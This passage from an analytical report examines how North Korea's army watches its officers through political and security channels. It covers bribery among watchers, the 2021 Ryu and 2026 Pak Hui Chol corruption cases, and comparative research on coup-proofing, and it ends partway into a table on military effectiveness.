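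One reason for such silence is that superiors punish political and security officers along with the commanders they watch. In August 2020 a soldier deserted from an engineering company of the First Corps and got home, past Pyongyang's checkpoints. The authorities arrested his unit's commander, platoon leader, political officer and security officer. Every officer in such a unit gains by hiding a scandal, as does a political officer who has co-signed a bad order. The practice probably makes officers more careful to prevent scandals but less honest about those that happen.

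Shared profit is the other reason. In November 2020 special forces brought in from outside to watch the guards on the Chinese border caught soldiers smuggling gold with six local residents, on the group's fifth trip. A firing squad shot four men from one border company, including its commanding officer and its political officer. Hutchinson's account comes from news outlets that used anonymous sources, but it is the clearest report of a commander and the political officer assigned to watch him committing a crime together.

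Inspectors from higher up also took bribes. A witness who managed supplies said that GPB investigators came to check the division's stores with orders from their own superiors to bring back a certain amount of money. They ignored misconduct unless it was very serious or political. Because their superiors required the money, replacing a greedy inspector would have changed little.

The three witnesses who served in the 1980s said corruption was not a major problem then, and two who served later never encountered it themselves. The other eleven had direct or indirect experience of it, and Hutchinson concludes that it has been widespread since at least the mid-2000s. In Radio Free Asia's *North Korea* (2009), a defector from the elite claimed that officers would give out information about nuclear test sites for a bribe.

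The rivalry Gause describes between the security agencies hardly appears at this level, perhaps because soldiers were too junior to notice it. One witness did say that young battalion officers, who were curious about foreign films, tended to overlook violations of the ban on them, while security officers made at least some effort to enforce it. But security officers watched the films too, according to a 2015 study of leaked army documents that Hutchinson cites. The evidence that pressure for results produces bad cases comes from the civilian side. A former secret police agent told an American commission that agents needed two or more cases to be promoted. According to Daily NK's *North Korean spy agency turns on its own informant*, officers in Hyesan arrested a money broker who had informed for them for years, and local people accused them of padding their numbers before a party congress.

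The army has tried to break up local bargains. One witness had a relative who smuggled goods over the border and paid three guards 30% of the profits. The army then began moving border guards to a new location every three years, and the relative found smuggling harder. Another witness described the "109 Group", a task force of officers who search colleagues' homes for foreign videos. Officers inspecting their own division might cover up what they found, so the First Division inspected the Second, the Second the Third, and the Third the First. No two divisions inspected each other, so they couldn't simply trade leniency. Both measures suggest that someone senior trusted outsiders more than local guards and inspectors.

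### A company commander who sells fuel

Suppose the commander of a transport company sells a few barrels of diesel to a trader in the nearest town. This example is invented, and the evidence for its steps comes from different units and decades.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drivers and supply soldiers see the fuel leave | Fear, or a share of the money | Inferred |
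| 2 | A squad informant tells the security officer | The informant owes the commander a favour | Informants documented; a report about fuel inferred |
| 3 | The security officer tells his senior at the regiment | A share of the profit | Posts documented by Gause; report and bribe inferred |
| 4 | The sergeant hears of it at a self-criticism session and tells the political officer | The sergeant's loyalty to the commander | Session documented; the rest inferred |
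| 5 | The political officer tells the political department above him | A share, or fear of blame | Report inferred; joint crime documented in the gold case |
| 6 | The commander records the fuel as used | He writes the report himself | Daily reports and false fuel figures documented |
| 7 | GPB inspectors check the stores | A payment | Documented by one witness |
| 8 | Somebody outside the unit complains | A bribe after the complaint | Documented for the smuggling security officer |

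The drivers and supply soldiers probably learn of the sale first. The commander can't easily buy off every informant, since he may not know who they are, but he could stop the reports at steps 3 and 5 with two payments, one to the security officer and one to the political officer. Both men work beside him and might share the blame if the sale came out.

The smuggler's 30% gives a rough idea of the cost. If the two officers each wanted that much, the commander would keep 40% of the money, and a third watcher at the same price would leave him with 10%. A fourth would make the sale unprofitable. Corrupt watchers can therefore deter some theft even if no report reaches the top. This assumes that each sets his price separately. Officers who know each other would more likely agree on a total that keeps the business going.

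A purely material check could help at step 6. Each evening a company reports the work it has done, and the report passes through battalion and regiment to the division. A commander can lie in it. An air force unit at Kaechon did so about aviation fuel, misstating its stock by more than five tons. The case appeared in a May 2020 report by the General Staff's Operations Bureau on supplies and war reserves, and Kim Jong Un responded with an order raising the penalties for military corruption. In describing the case, Hutchinson credits neither the political nor the security channel. Measuring the fuel in a tank requires no informants, although the person who measures it can still lie.

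Punishment after exposure depends heavily on whether the crime looks political. Several witnesses said that bribes worked for ordinary offences and failed for political ones. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea sends army officer to prison camp for leaking 'secret' information* describes a company commander in Hyesan whom the authorities arrested as he tried to deliver materials about life in North Korea to Chinese buyers. Its sources said Kim himself ordered the punishment of the commander, his family and one of his soldiers. Our fuel seller would want his case treated as an ordinary offence. But the security officer with the USB drive was carrying information about South Korea and still bought his way out, so the boundary seems negotiable.

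If nobody accepts his money, he presumably goes before a military court and then to a labour unit or a firing squad. Gause can only presume this sequence because very little information exists on how the army handles its cases.

### The Ryu case

In a 2021 case, a complaint got through from outside all of the unit's own channels. Daily NK's *Seventh General Bureau official publicly executed for engaging in "corrupt construction practices"* (2021) describes a 52-year-old major general named Ryu, who sat on the political committee of the army bureau in charge of national construction projects. The state told the army's building units how many people each Pyongyang apartment block should house and left the rest to them. Officers could alter the interiors to fit in more apartments than planned and sell the extra ones. For many years, Ryu took money in advance from rich traders, with whom he had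 school and personal ties, and promised them apartments.

He also kept several mistresses. One of them, a woman in her thirties, found him with a younger woman and went to the petitions office of the party's Central Committee. She handed over a recording of herself complaining to Ryu that she had put money into the project and still had no apartment. The party's Discipline Inspection Department opened an investigation and arrested him. Military prosecutors could have handled the case, but the party kept it because Ryu was a political official. The recording also implicated commanders of construction units, and the MSC confined about ten people. A firing squad shot Ryu on 15 May 2021 in front of about 3,000 people.

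Party investigators arrested the political official, while the MSC arrested the others. This fits Kim Dong Su's claim that security officers may not go after political officers. The MSC also became involved only after a party department had the evidence, though one case can't prove that such a rule exists.

The woman who complained came from a family that had supplied officials to the Guard Command, and she was a major investor in its tobacco company, so the petitions office had reasons to take her seriously. A construction soldier with the same recording might have fared worse. Like the smuggler's wife, she was close to the offender, had a grievance and wasn't paid by any of the agencies that monitor the army. The GPB and the MSC had years to find the scheme, but the report mentions no action by either before she came forward. Some people in Pyongyang suspected that the authorities shot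 Ryu quickly because he could have named many party officials. If they were right, the department that exposed the scheme also protected those officials.

### Who the witnesses are

Eleven of the sixteen witnesses described bribery, but so small a sample can't establish how common it is in an army of over a million. Hutchinson's questions also mainly concerned how information reaches soldiers, and the largest group of them dealt with unofficial news and films from abroad. Someone from the organisation that found the witnesses sat in on every interview.

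The sample covers most branches and regions but includes few witnesses from the positions most relevant to this report. Only one served in a border guard unit on the Chinese frontier, and that witness gave the best account of informants and of the smuggling security officer. One had been a security officer, and Hutchinson's list of occupations includes no political officers, so most of the evidence on the political channel comes from people it watched. Many escapees had to bribe somebody to get out, so they tend to know about bribes and probably describe a more corrupt army than the average soldier would.

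In a larger 2012 study, Lee Kyo-duk and Chung Kyu-sup of the Korea Institute for National Unification, a South Korean research body, combined leaked army documents with a survey of 200 former soldiers and sorted indiscipline into eight kinds. According to Hutchinson's account of the study, theft of supplies is widespread at every rank, and 5% to 10% of soldiers desert at least once. The documents are a useful check because the army wrote them for its own use. But the survey is fourteen years old, and it may share the interviews' bias because it also drew on escapees.

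None of Hutchinson's witnesses served after 2019, so they can't describe how the channels changed after Kim tightened the law on foreign films in December 2020, or after he set up a new party department that year to inspect officers.

Anonymous contacts inside the country fill some of that gap. They are most reliable on events that many people could see. About 3,000 people watched Ryu die, so other outlets would have a fair chance of exposing a false report of his execution. But very few people could have heard the recording, and the contact in Pyongyang may have picked up the story of the jealous mistress from gossip.

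## Cases in which the channels caught or missed wrongdoing, 1995 to 2026

Ryu fell because a private investor complained about him. Most of the other known cases since 1995 concern more senior men, several of whom ran one of the channels. Each case is a rough test of the channels, because somebody hid something that certain watchers were in a position to see, and either one of them reported it or nobody did for years.

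### The Sixth Corps and Hwang Pyong So

The Sixth Corps affair of 1995 is the hardest case to use as evidence. Accounts disagree on whether the corps's political and security officers had joined its commanders in the wrongdoing, and on who exposed it. The security service's promotion to a command fits the claim that it helped uncover the corruption, but the prospect of promotion also gave it a reason to exaggerate its role. Either the political and security officers took part, and all the chains in the headquarters colluded until outsiders intervened, or they missed or kept quiet about something so serious that loyalist troops had to storm the building.

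Hwang Pyong So ran the GPB from 2014 to 2017 and lost the post after an inspection. South Korea's National Intelligence Service told lawmakers that the party had punished Hwang and his first deputy, Kim Won Hong, after the first inspection of the GPB in 20 years, led by party vice-chairman Choe Ryong Hae (Daily NK, *Party reasserts power over military with inspection of General Political Bureau*). Choe had apparently just become head of the OGD, according to a news agency report cited in North Korea Leadership Watch's *Choe Ryong Hae to OGD?* This is how the formal system should work, with the OGD checking the bureau below it.

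It is less clear what the inspectors found. The intelligence service attributed the punishment to Hwang's "inappropriate attitude towards the Party", while AFP's *N. Korea confirms dismissal of top military general* (2018) cites news reports that he took bribes. Inspectors can find bribes in an account book, but the leader has usually noticed a bad attitude already. Kim may have decided to remove Hwang before sending the inspectors, in which case they detected little. The 20-year gap between inspections is more informative, because an official who began selling favours in the GPB soon after the previous one could have retired before this one.

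The consequences were mild. Hwang went to a party school for re-education, and by late February 2018 North Korea Leadership Watch's *Hwang Pyong So* listed him as a deputy director of the OGD, the department whose chief had just inspected him. Kim Won Hong had headed the civilian secret police until he was purged. NK News' *How should we interpret purges in the North Korean secret police?* describes that purge and lists corruption and abuse of power among the alleged offences. He then became the second-ranking official in the GPB.

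By 2020 the party had reportedly set up another department, this one to inspect GPB officials. It is probably the same department that Pak Jong Chon, a veteran general, headed in 2025. The department could help a great deal if it had its own people in the units. If it only reads the files that the GPB already sends to the OGD, it adds little, and it and the OGD may each assume that the other is checking.

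### The reshuffle of May 2025

On 21 May 2025 a new destroyer partly capsized at its launch in Chongjin while Kim Jong Un watched, so no channel had to report it. The CMC ran the inquiry itself and, according to 38 North, referred the port's chief engineer, the head of the hull workshop and a deputy manager to "the law-enforcement organ", which may mean the police or the prosecutors. A week later the CMC demoted the GPB's director, Jong Kyong Thaek, and replaced the MSC's director, Jo Kyong Chol.

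The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim demotes director of military's general political bureau* presents the reshuffle as a response to the accident. 38 North points out that state media did not mention the ship in their report of the meeting, which dealt mainly with the party's control of the army. Neither director faced a public accusation. It seems more likely that Kim thought the political side had grown slack than that anyone had exposed an offence.

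He may not have known how right he was, because the official who handled the GPB's personnel had by then been selling army posts for about three years. At least ten generals changed jobs after the meeting, and the CMC sent out new political commissars to tighten discipline. The official's bureau would normally have prepared at least some of the files on them, though nobody has confirmed that it did. The reshuffle at the top left the official in place for another 13 months and may have given him more posts to sell.

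### How Pak Hui Chol sold posts

State media had never named Pak Hui Chol in his army post before June 2026. He was a major general, a one-star rank in North Korea, and headed the GPB's Organization Bureau with the title of vice-director for organisational affairs.

*“反腐少将”被查，朝鲜领导层重大调整* (2026), an article in the Beijing magazine China Newsweek, explains why Pak's rank of major general is misleading. Outside observers believe that the holder of this post is chosen and sent to the GPB by the OGD rather than promoted from among the army's political officers. He runs party organisation, discipline and anti-corruption work in units throughout the army. The party made Kim Yong Ul, also a major general, a full member of its Central Committee at the same meeting where he replaced Pak. Pak had therefore probably been a member too, unlike most of the army's senior generals.

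All accounts of Pak's crimes go back to the state news agency, KCNA, or the party newspaper, Rodong Sinmun. They allege that for four years he took large bribes from officers who wanted promotion and gave important jobs to confidants and flatterers. Seoul Shinmun (2026), summarising the party newspaper, adds that he took state money, supplies and apartments and squandered them on a dissolute life. KCNA's English dispatch, quoted in The Korea Times' *NK leader denounces corruption in military at rare meeting* (2026), accuses him of creating "special illusions about him". This seems to mean that he encouraged officers to look up to him personally, which in North Korea is the supreme leader's privilege. 38 North describes the network he built as a "shadow hierarchy".

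This kind of trade spreads down the ranks because an officer who has paid for a post has to earn the money back, and the easiest way is to sell something himself, such as a good assessment or a lenient inspection. GPB investigators were already collecting money for their superiors when Hutchinson's witnesses served, so Pak, who took his post in 2022, can't have started the practice, though he may have expanded it.

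The Central Committee met from 20 to 22 June 2026, with the army's main commanders present, and heard that the CMC had decided to hand Pak to the legal authorities. It also removed him from the party's central leadership. On 10 July, party, government and army officials gathered in Pyongyang with Kim to hear the findings, and the Supreme Court sentenced Pak and his accomplices. KCNA did not disclose the sentences. China Newsweek's later *少将“花天酒地”，朝鲜宣布对特大腐败分子的判决* (2026) infers from the wording of the communiqué that some of Pak's subordinates in the army's political organs were among the guilty.

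Sources differ on whether the CMC opened its inquiry before or after the plenum. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti and Seoul Shinmun report that it opened in late June, before the plenum, while China Newsweek puts it afterward. The first order makes more sense because the plenum announced a CMC decision about Pak, but the CMC may have decided to hand him over and then opened a formal case a few days later.

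According to RIA Novosti, Kim told the July meeting that the very man with the duty and power to restrain, expose and eliminate corruption had used that power for his own profit and become the ringleader. Kim called this the essence of the affair and a political crime against the party's line. AFP, as relayed in Digi24's *Un înalt oficial din Coreea de Nord a fost demis*, notes that the regime usually reserves such language for the gravest cases. Kim also told the discipline and investigation staff of every unit to take heed, according to Asia Today's *北, 이례적 당·정·군 연합회의...군 주요 간부 ‘특대형 부정부패’*.

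He concluded that such crimes cannot be prevented unless the country steadily intensifies education and control of its officials, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader stresses "principle, uprightness" at meeting addressing corruption* (2026). Until that June, Pak had held much of the responsibility for controlling officials in the army.

### How he came to light

Nobody has said publicly who first reported him. Investigators seem to have had most of their evidence before June, since the scheme had run for four years and the sentences came only 18 days after the plenum ended. 38 North refers to a "months-long high-level intervention", which could mean that the inquiry began in the spring or could include the aftermath up to August.

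Later personnel changes give a weak hint. The June plenum dismissed Kim Jae Ryong, head of the OGD, from all his posts. KCNA gave no reason, but Segye Ilbo's *‘김정은 최측근’ 조용원, 석달 만에 당 조직비서로…당·군 기강잡기 본격화* interprets the dismissal as punishment for poor supervision. The heads of the other two bodies were promoted. In August the MSC's director, Yu Kwang U, became a full member of the Political Bureau, the party's top decision-making body, in a seat that Kim Jong Un fills at his own discretion. The GPB's director, Kim Song Gi, became defence minister.

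If Kim promoted the two men for catching Pak, then the MSC or the GPB's new leadership found him. Both men were fairly new to their jobs, since their predecessors were still in office in early May 2025. A newcomer has no part in an old arrangement and little to fear from exposing it. But Kim may equally have promoted them because he had jobs to fill. An officer who lost a post to a richer rival could also have exposed Pak by complaining directly to the party, as Ryu's investor did.

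### Four years under five watchers

On paper, at least five bodies could have stopped Pak: the GPB's own director, the MSC, the OGD, the party department for inspecting GPB officials, and the Discipline Inspection Department, which had arrested Ryu. If each had an independent 20% chance of catching him in any one year (an illustrative figure), the chance that all five would miss him for four years would be about 1% (0.8 to the power of 20). He would have had an even chance of lasting that long only if each body's yearly chance was below 4%, so either each body was very weak or they tended to fail together.

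The details of the case point towards linked failures, though luck is a third possibility. If a hundred officials were running schemes like this one, we would expect one scheme to last four years, and that one would grow large enough to make the news.

Two things could have kept the OGD from exposing Pak. It gets its routine reports on the army through the GPB's organisation division, so Pak could have edited what the department read about his own bureau. And if the OGD does choose the holder of his post, exposing him would have meant admitting to Kim that it had chosen badly. In China Newsweek's view, this tie explains why the OGD's chief lost his job over the scandal and the GPB's director did not.

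Yet Kim Jae Ryong had led the OGD for only about four months. Jo Yong Won was the party's organisation secretary from 2021 until around the party congress of February 2026, so he was in charge for nearly all of Pak's four years. Lee's study of Jo's career, *북한의 권력 엘리트 조용원의 부상과 역할 변화 연구*, describes him as Kim Jong Un's disciplinarian. Kim Jae Ryong had previously headed the discipline department (Kwon 2026, *Kim Yo Jong’s role expands after promotion*), so he may have been punished for failing to catch Pak in two different jobs.

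The MSC's failure is harder to explain, because it has its own agents inside the GPB. But if Kim Dong Su is right about the ban on spying on political officers, those agents were not allowed to watch Pak closely. Pak's power over careers may also have mattered, because he managed personnel for the defence ministry, to which the MSC once formally belonged. If it still did, an MSC officer who opened a file on Pak was risking his own promotion. The MSC may also have reported Pak years earlier, only for somebody higher up to suppress the report. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a report ever existed.

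The people who bought posts from Pak had no wish to talk, because a buyer is as guilty as the seller and loses the post if the sale comes out. An officer passed over for one of these posts had a grievance, but his obvious route for a complaint ran through a political officer whose own career depended on Pak's bureau.

This case can be used to argue for either a single auditor or several watchers. Pak's office was close to being the single auditor of whether army appointments were honest and party discipline was kept, and no other office did the same work. Other bodies were supposed to catch him if he became corrupt, but one relied on him for information and had probably appointed him, and another may have lacked permission to investigate. The case is strong evidence against relying on supervisors who depend on the office they supervise, but much weaker evidence against using watchers who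 collect their own information.

### What Kim changed

Kim first changed the head of the OGD. Jo Yong Won had moved in March to chair the parliament's standing committee, and the June plenum recalled him to run the department again. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, told Segye Ilbo that the move was highly unusual and showed that the party's need for control comes before rank in the state. Jo knows the OGD well because he started there as a junior official. But if anyone in the department looks into how Pak lasted so long, they will mostly be examining the years when Jo was in charge.

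Larger changes came at a CMC meeting on 29 August, which only the commission's members attended. Xinhua's *DPRK ruling party convenes key military meeting* (2026) lists them. Yu Kwang U left the MSC to become first vice-director of the GPB. Om Ju Ho, the air force's political commissar, took over the MSC. Kim Song Gi replaced No Kwang Chol as defence minister, and No moved to the party's department for the arms industry. Pak Jong Chon, who had lost his posts in February, returned as a vice-chairman of the CMC.

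The other vice-chairman is Jong Kyong Thaek, the GPB director whom the CMC demoted in May 2025. 38 North believes the two divide the work, with Jong handling political management and compliance and Pak Jong Chon handling modernisation and operations. Jong now oversees the effort to prevent another such scheme, although he was Pak Hui Chol's immediate superior for part of the four years and was one of the people who missed it.

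38 North also infers that the CMC probably spread reporting and authority lines across several departments, weakening the OGD's hold on the GPB, and that Jo came back partly to steady this transition. The public evidence for this is thin. No official report describes the change, and in Xinhua's account, KCNA mentioned only "structural reorganization plans" for defence affairs, which could refer to many different changes.

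Other analysts think the party is tightening its control. The journalist Lee argues in *北, 새 인물 키우지 못했나...'회전문 인사' 되풀이하는 김정은* that Kim brought back Jo and Pak Jong Chon to strengthen the party's control over the army and its officials. It would be odd for Kim to put his closest aide in charge of the OGD if he wanted to weaken it, though perhaps only a strong chief could make the department give up any power. Both readings could be right if the party as a whole gains control while the OGD loses its monopoly on that control.

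If 38 North is right, the change addresses the worst flaw in the Pak case, because a report on a corrupt vice-director could reach the top without passing through the department that appointed him. How much this helps depends on whether the other departments gather their own information, and there is no public evidence that they do.

Kim Song Gi's new job may have the opposite effect, but sources differ on which posts he now holds. 38 North thinks he is both defence minister and director of the GPB, which it says has not happened for over 30 years and may be temporary. Korea JoongAng Daily calls him "previously" the GPB's director. The Korea Times' *N. Korea replaces defense minister with Kim Song-gi in military reshuffle* (2026) reports his appointment as minister, but neither it nor Xinhua says whether he gave up the older post. None of the detailed accounts of the meeting names a successor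 at the GPB, which supports 38 North's reading. If he holds both posts, the GPB's accountants audit trading companies that belong to his own ministry.

No further change to the heads of the army's channels was known by early December 2026. Jo was still overseeing the OGD when he travelled to Beijing with Kim Jong Un, according to The Standard's *Who is accompanying North Korean leader Kim Jong Un* (2026). Kim Jae Ryong also went, now as a vice-director of a party department. More appointments may follow, because the party has called a plenum for the same month as a full session of parliament, according to Chung's *North Korean legislators break tradition, move major meetings into same month* (2026).

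Kim Jae Ryong's quick return fits a pattern of mild penalties at the top. Hwang was back in a senior post within months, and Jong rose higher than before. The authorities were much harsher with the company-level watchers they arrested over one deserter. Mild penalties give supervisors less reason to hide a scandal, because they expect to survive it, but also less reason to be careful.

Ordinary North Koreans apparently doubt that the case will change much. A source in Hyesan told Daily NK (2026) that officials lie low after such cases and then resume their old behavior. Some residents joke that bribes will now cost more to cover the greater risk. A harsher penalty does raise the price an official will accept for a post, which will deter some buyers, but those who expect to earn the most from the post will still pay.

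### Swapping the watchers

The August appointments moved a security chief to the political channel and put a political officer in charge of the security channel. Such moves have precedents, and they might break up cliques or make the two channels less independent of each other.

Pak's case is the best argument for rotating people, because he stayed in one job for four years. The army moved its border guards every three years but left the man who controlled its appointments in place for longer. The MSC, the GPB and the OGD all changed heads at least once during Pak's four years, but this did not disrupt his trade immediately, because buyers dealt with him and his followers. The changes may have helped eventually. He fell 13 months after the MSC got a new head and about four months after the OGD did, but two dates can't show that the new heads were responsible.

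Yu's move could help in another way. If the MSC held files on corrupt political officers but lacked permission to act on them, Yu knows what is in them, and as first vice-director of the GPB he can probably discipline or transfer those officers. If Kim Song Gi has two jobs, Yu may be running much of the bureau day to day.

The risk is that each man used to work in the body that watches his current one. Yu has former subordinates in the MSC. Om, the new head of the MSC, spent at least part of his career under the GPB, whose personnel chief until June was Pak, so he may owe his previous promotion to the network that the MSC should now be tracing. That is only a possibility, and no source accuses Om of anything. But he may expose old colleagues if he investigates the GPB hard. Any old crimes that Yu finds in the GPB would be ones the MSC missed while he commanded it.

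An exchange between two bodies also makes it easier for them to trade favours. The army avoided this problem when it had three divisions inspect one another in a circle, but the GPB and the MSC are only two bodies. A bargain would be harder to strike if some officers for the top posts came from a third source, or if nobody could investigate a unit in which he had served.

But the pool of candidates is small. Han (2025), in *북한의 8차 당대회 이후 노동당 인사개편 평가*, a study from the Asan Institute in Seoul, found that the party reshuffled its leadership about every six months after the 2021 congress. The heads of its propaganda, personnel and discipline departments changed often, but outsiders had very little chance of joining the leadership. Han attributes this partly to Kim's preference for people he already knows, and calls the result revolving-door appointments. The same few dozen people therefore keep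 meeting in different jobs. Rotation gives any two of them less time to build a scheme together, but it also gives each of them friends, obligations and shared secrets in every body that might later investigate him.

The swap probably helps on balance for a year or two, while Yu and Om don't know their new staffs well and everyone remembers what happened to Pak. After that, its effect depends on whether Kim keeps moving people and whether he ever brings in anyone from outside the circle.

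### The cases side by side

| Case | What the offenders hid | Who could have seen it | Who exposed it | Time before exposure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Corps, 1995 | Corruption, perhaps a plot | The corps's political and security officers | Disputed; allegedly the security service | Unknown | Executions; the security service became a command |
| Hwang Pyong So, 2017 | Bribes, according to news reports | MSC, OGD | An inspection led by the OGD's reported chief | Up to 3 years; 20 years since the last inspection | New GPB director; by 2020, reportedly a new department to inspect the GPB |
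| Reshuffle of May 2025 | Nothing made public | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | GPB director demoted; MSC director replaced |
| Pak Hui Chol, 2026 | Sale of posts, bribes, theft of state property | GPB director, MSC, OGD, two other party departments | Unknown; the CMC opened the case | About 4 years | OGD chief dismissed; a security chief moved to the GPB and a commissar to the MSC |

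Readers can't calculate a success rate for any channel from the table, because it omits undetected schemes and cases that the watchers settled quietly. If the MSC catches ten corrupt colonels a year and the regime tells nobody, the table will show none of them.

What we know about these cases also depends on what the regime chooses to reveal. State media never announced Hwang's dismissal, and outsiders could confirm it only when a report on a parade in February 2018 named another man as the GPB's director. In January 2025 Kim publicised two cases of indiscipline and had the party dissolve a county committee for a drinking party, but China Newsweek observes that the state had almost never disclosed corruption at the top of the army. The Pak case was a departure from that practice. We can't tell from a change in publicity like this whether corruption had grown or the watchers had improved.

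Kim had his own reasons to make an example of Pak. Analysts cited in *A purge among North Korean generals* (Park, 2026) said the meeting was a warning to generals who had grown comfortable with the army's expanding economic power. Yang Moo-jin, a professor at the University of North Korean Studies, summed up Kim's message to them as "You are under round-the-clock surveillance." Pak's four years suggest that officials like him, at least, were not watched that closely.

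A story about one ringleader also suits everyone who supervised or paid him. The published accounts leave out how many officers bought posts from Pak and whether they still hold them. Some of the buyers may be political officers, whose job includes watching commanders for corruption.

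## Comparisons across countries: coups prevented and battles lost

Pak Hui Chol sold army posts for four years, and as far as anyone knows this never put Kim Jong Un in danger of losing power. Researchers who compare armies across countries mostly study the larger threats of coups and defeat in war. They seldom count bribes, so they can't say how well several watchers catch someone like Pak. But they can compare rulers who fell with rulers who survived, which is impossible within North Korea because no Kim has ever fallen.

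### Guards who can shoot and officers who can report

Political scientists call anything a ruler does to make a coup harder "coup-proofing." Drawing on James Quinlivan's work on the Middle East, Byman and Lind list the usual methods: putting relatives in command, spending lavishly on the military, creating parallel armed forces and building rival security agencies.

Parallel forces and rival agencies protect a ruler in different ways, though they look similar on an organization chart. A presidential guard can fight plotters even if nobody foresaw the coup. A security officer can only warn the ruler about them, so he helps mainly before a coup begins.

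North Korea has both guard forces and informers. In 2010 Byman and Lind put the Guard Command at about 50,000 men, with their own tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Pyongyang Defense Command at about 70,000. They discuss the MSC in the same paragraph, as part of a "parallel military", although the only role they give it is surveillance. A reader could easily mistake a finding about guards for one about informers.

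The best-known finding is that coup attempts succeed less often where rulers set other armed forces, such as guards, against the regular army. De Bruin (2018) calls this "counterbalancing" in *Preventing Coups d'état*, which combines data on many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies. She finds that it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the coup, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate several forces. Those soldiers presumably expect to lose their position under a government that the army installs.

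Counterbalancing doesn't seem to make coup attempts rarer, though. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), a summary of De Bruin's later book, explains that a rival force breeds resentment in the regular army and can provoke new attempts. A rival force also makes an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. Suppose a new guard cuts the share of coup attempts that succeed from half to a quarter. The ruler is safer, unless resentment doubles the number of attempts, which would leave the expected number of successful coups unchanged.

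A scholar who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to see whether the book's results would hold with other measures of counterbalancing, since researchers have counted rival forces in several ways.

I don't think much of this carries over to political and security officers. A commissar has no battalion to resist a coup with, so the mechanism De Bruin found is mostly unavailable to him. But an informer can expose a plot before it becomes an attempt, so a guard unit's failure to deter plotters doesn't mean that informers fail too.

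Studies of coup-proofing as a whole disagree about whether it prevents coups. Powell finds in a doctoral dissertation that it does, but that authoritarian leaders who do a lot of it while at high risk of a coup are more likely to face an insurgency. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and finds that coups became less common over time. But a ruler's risk of being ousted by a coup at some point in his reign stayed the same, even in coup-proofed autocracies.

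The two results may be compatible. A ruler with a 5% risk of a successful coup each year has about a one-in-three chance of falling within eight years, and a ruler with a 2% yearly risk has the same chance within twenty. If coup-proofing lowers the yearly risk and rulers therefore stay longer, their chance of being overthrown at some point in their reign may not fall, so Powell's result for individual years and Albrecht's for whole reigns could both be right.

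Albrecht also finds that plotters tend to act just after a change of ruler or near the end of a very long reign, and that they succeed more often when the central military leadership backs them. The second finding supports the MSC's focus on the high command. North Korea has been through two changes of ruler. Kim Jong Il had fourteen years as designated heir before his father died in 1994. Byman and Lind warned in 2010 that he had done much less to prepare his own succession, and that his sudden death might bring down the regime. He died in December 2011, his son took over, and no coup followed.

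### The Soviet Union's clients

*The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), by the political scientist Adam Casey, comes closer to testing reporting channels. It covers foreign sponsorship of all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, France or the United Kingdom had no association with a regime's survival, but Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse.

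Casey attributes the difference to what the patrons did to their clients' armies. Moscow helped its clients copy its own system, in which a party organisation and a security service worked inside the armed forces, while Western governments mostly tried to make armies stronger. In a 2024 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, he says the stronger militaries led to instability in the longer term.

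This is probably the best evidence that party control of an army protects a ruler, but Soviet sponsorship involved more than party control. Byman and Lind note that Moscow also sent troops into Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary to defend friendly governments, and such help can keep a regime in power without commissars. The Soviets may also have preferred to sponsor parties that already had firm control of their soldiers. And because the comparison is between patrons, it can't show whether a party channel and a security channel together do better than either alone.

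North Korea offers a small check on the first of these problems. The regime has lasted about 35 years since Soviet aid stopped in the early 1990s. If the patron's money and troops had been the whole explanation, it should have fallen along with the others. The army kept its political and security officers after the aid ended, which fits Casey's argument. But China continued to send oil and food, so North Korea never had to manage entirely without a patron.

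Even if party control prevents coups, the army may still not defend the ruler against a popular uprising. Party control was also strong in Eastern Europe's armies, and no general overthrew those governments, but crowds did in 1989. Byman and Lind, citing earlier work, write that the middle ranks of the armed forces abandoned their communist rulers despite having done well under them.

Iran shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a reporting channel. After the 1979 revolution, the new government set up an ideological organisation to monitor the regular army's loyalty and performance, according to Literary Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*. It also created the Revolutionary Guards, a rival army. The government has survived, but because it adopted both measures at about the same time, it would be hard to tell statistically which of them mattered.

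### One secret police force or several

The political scientist Sheena Greitens compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under dictatorship in her 2016 book *Dictators and Their Secret Police*. She argues that a ruler who mainly fears a coup splits his security apparatus among competing agencies and staffs it from a narrow group. The dilemma is that a single agency that recruits widely would know more about the population, which makes it the better choice for a ruler who mainly fears a popular revolt.

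When security work is split among several agencies, they keep information from each other and compete to look zealous, so they tend to use more violence while knowing less about the people they target. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government unified its security agencies in the early 1950s, and violence fell as surveillance improved.

Greitens's argument implies that, on the four criteria for judging watchers, several rival agencies produce more false alarms and perhaps detect less. It is the closest this literature comes to a case for the single auditor. It also fits the rivalry Gause describes among North Korea's agencies.

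She studies the policing of civilians, however. A regiment has a fixed list of members who live together and report every day, so a watcher needs fewer contacts than in a city to know what is going on. Her measure of violence also leaves out how a split protects the ruler from his own security chiefs.

### Armies organised to fight

In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied how precautions against coups affect armies in battle. She looked for wars between states alike in wealth, population, type of government and what they stood to lose, and chose North and South Vietnam from 1961 to 1975 and Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988. All four governments were undemocratic and interfered heavily in their armies. If interference by itself ruined armies, all four should have fought about equally badly.

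North Vietnam fought far better than South Vietnam, although the South had an equally large population, a similar economy and massive American aid. North Vietnam's army had political officers throughout, and the party controlled it at least as firmly as the Saigon government controlled its own forces. Political officers alone therefore can't explain why some armies fight badly.

Talmadge argues that the form of interference matters more than the amount. She looks at promotion, training, command and the handling of information, and describes two extremes that real armies approach to different degrees. She did not grade the KPA, so the last column of the table applies her scheme to it, using evidence from Hutchinson, Kim Dong Su, North Korea Leadership Watch and the Pak case.

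| Practice | Army organised to fight | Army organised against coups | The KPA |
|---|---|---|---|
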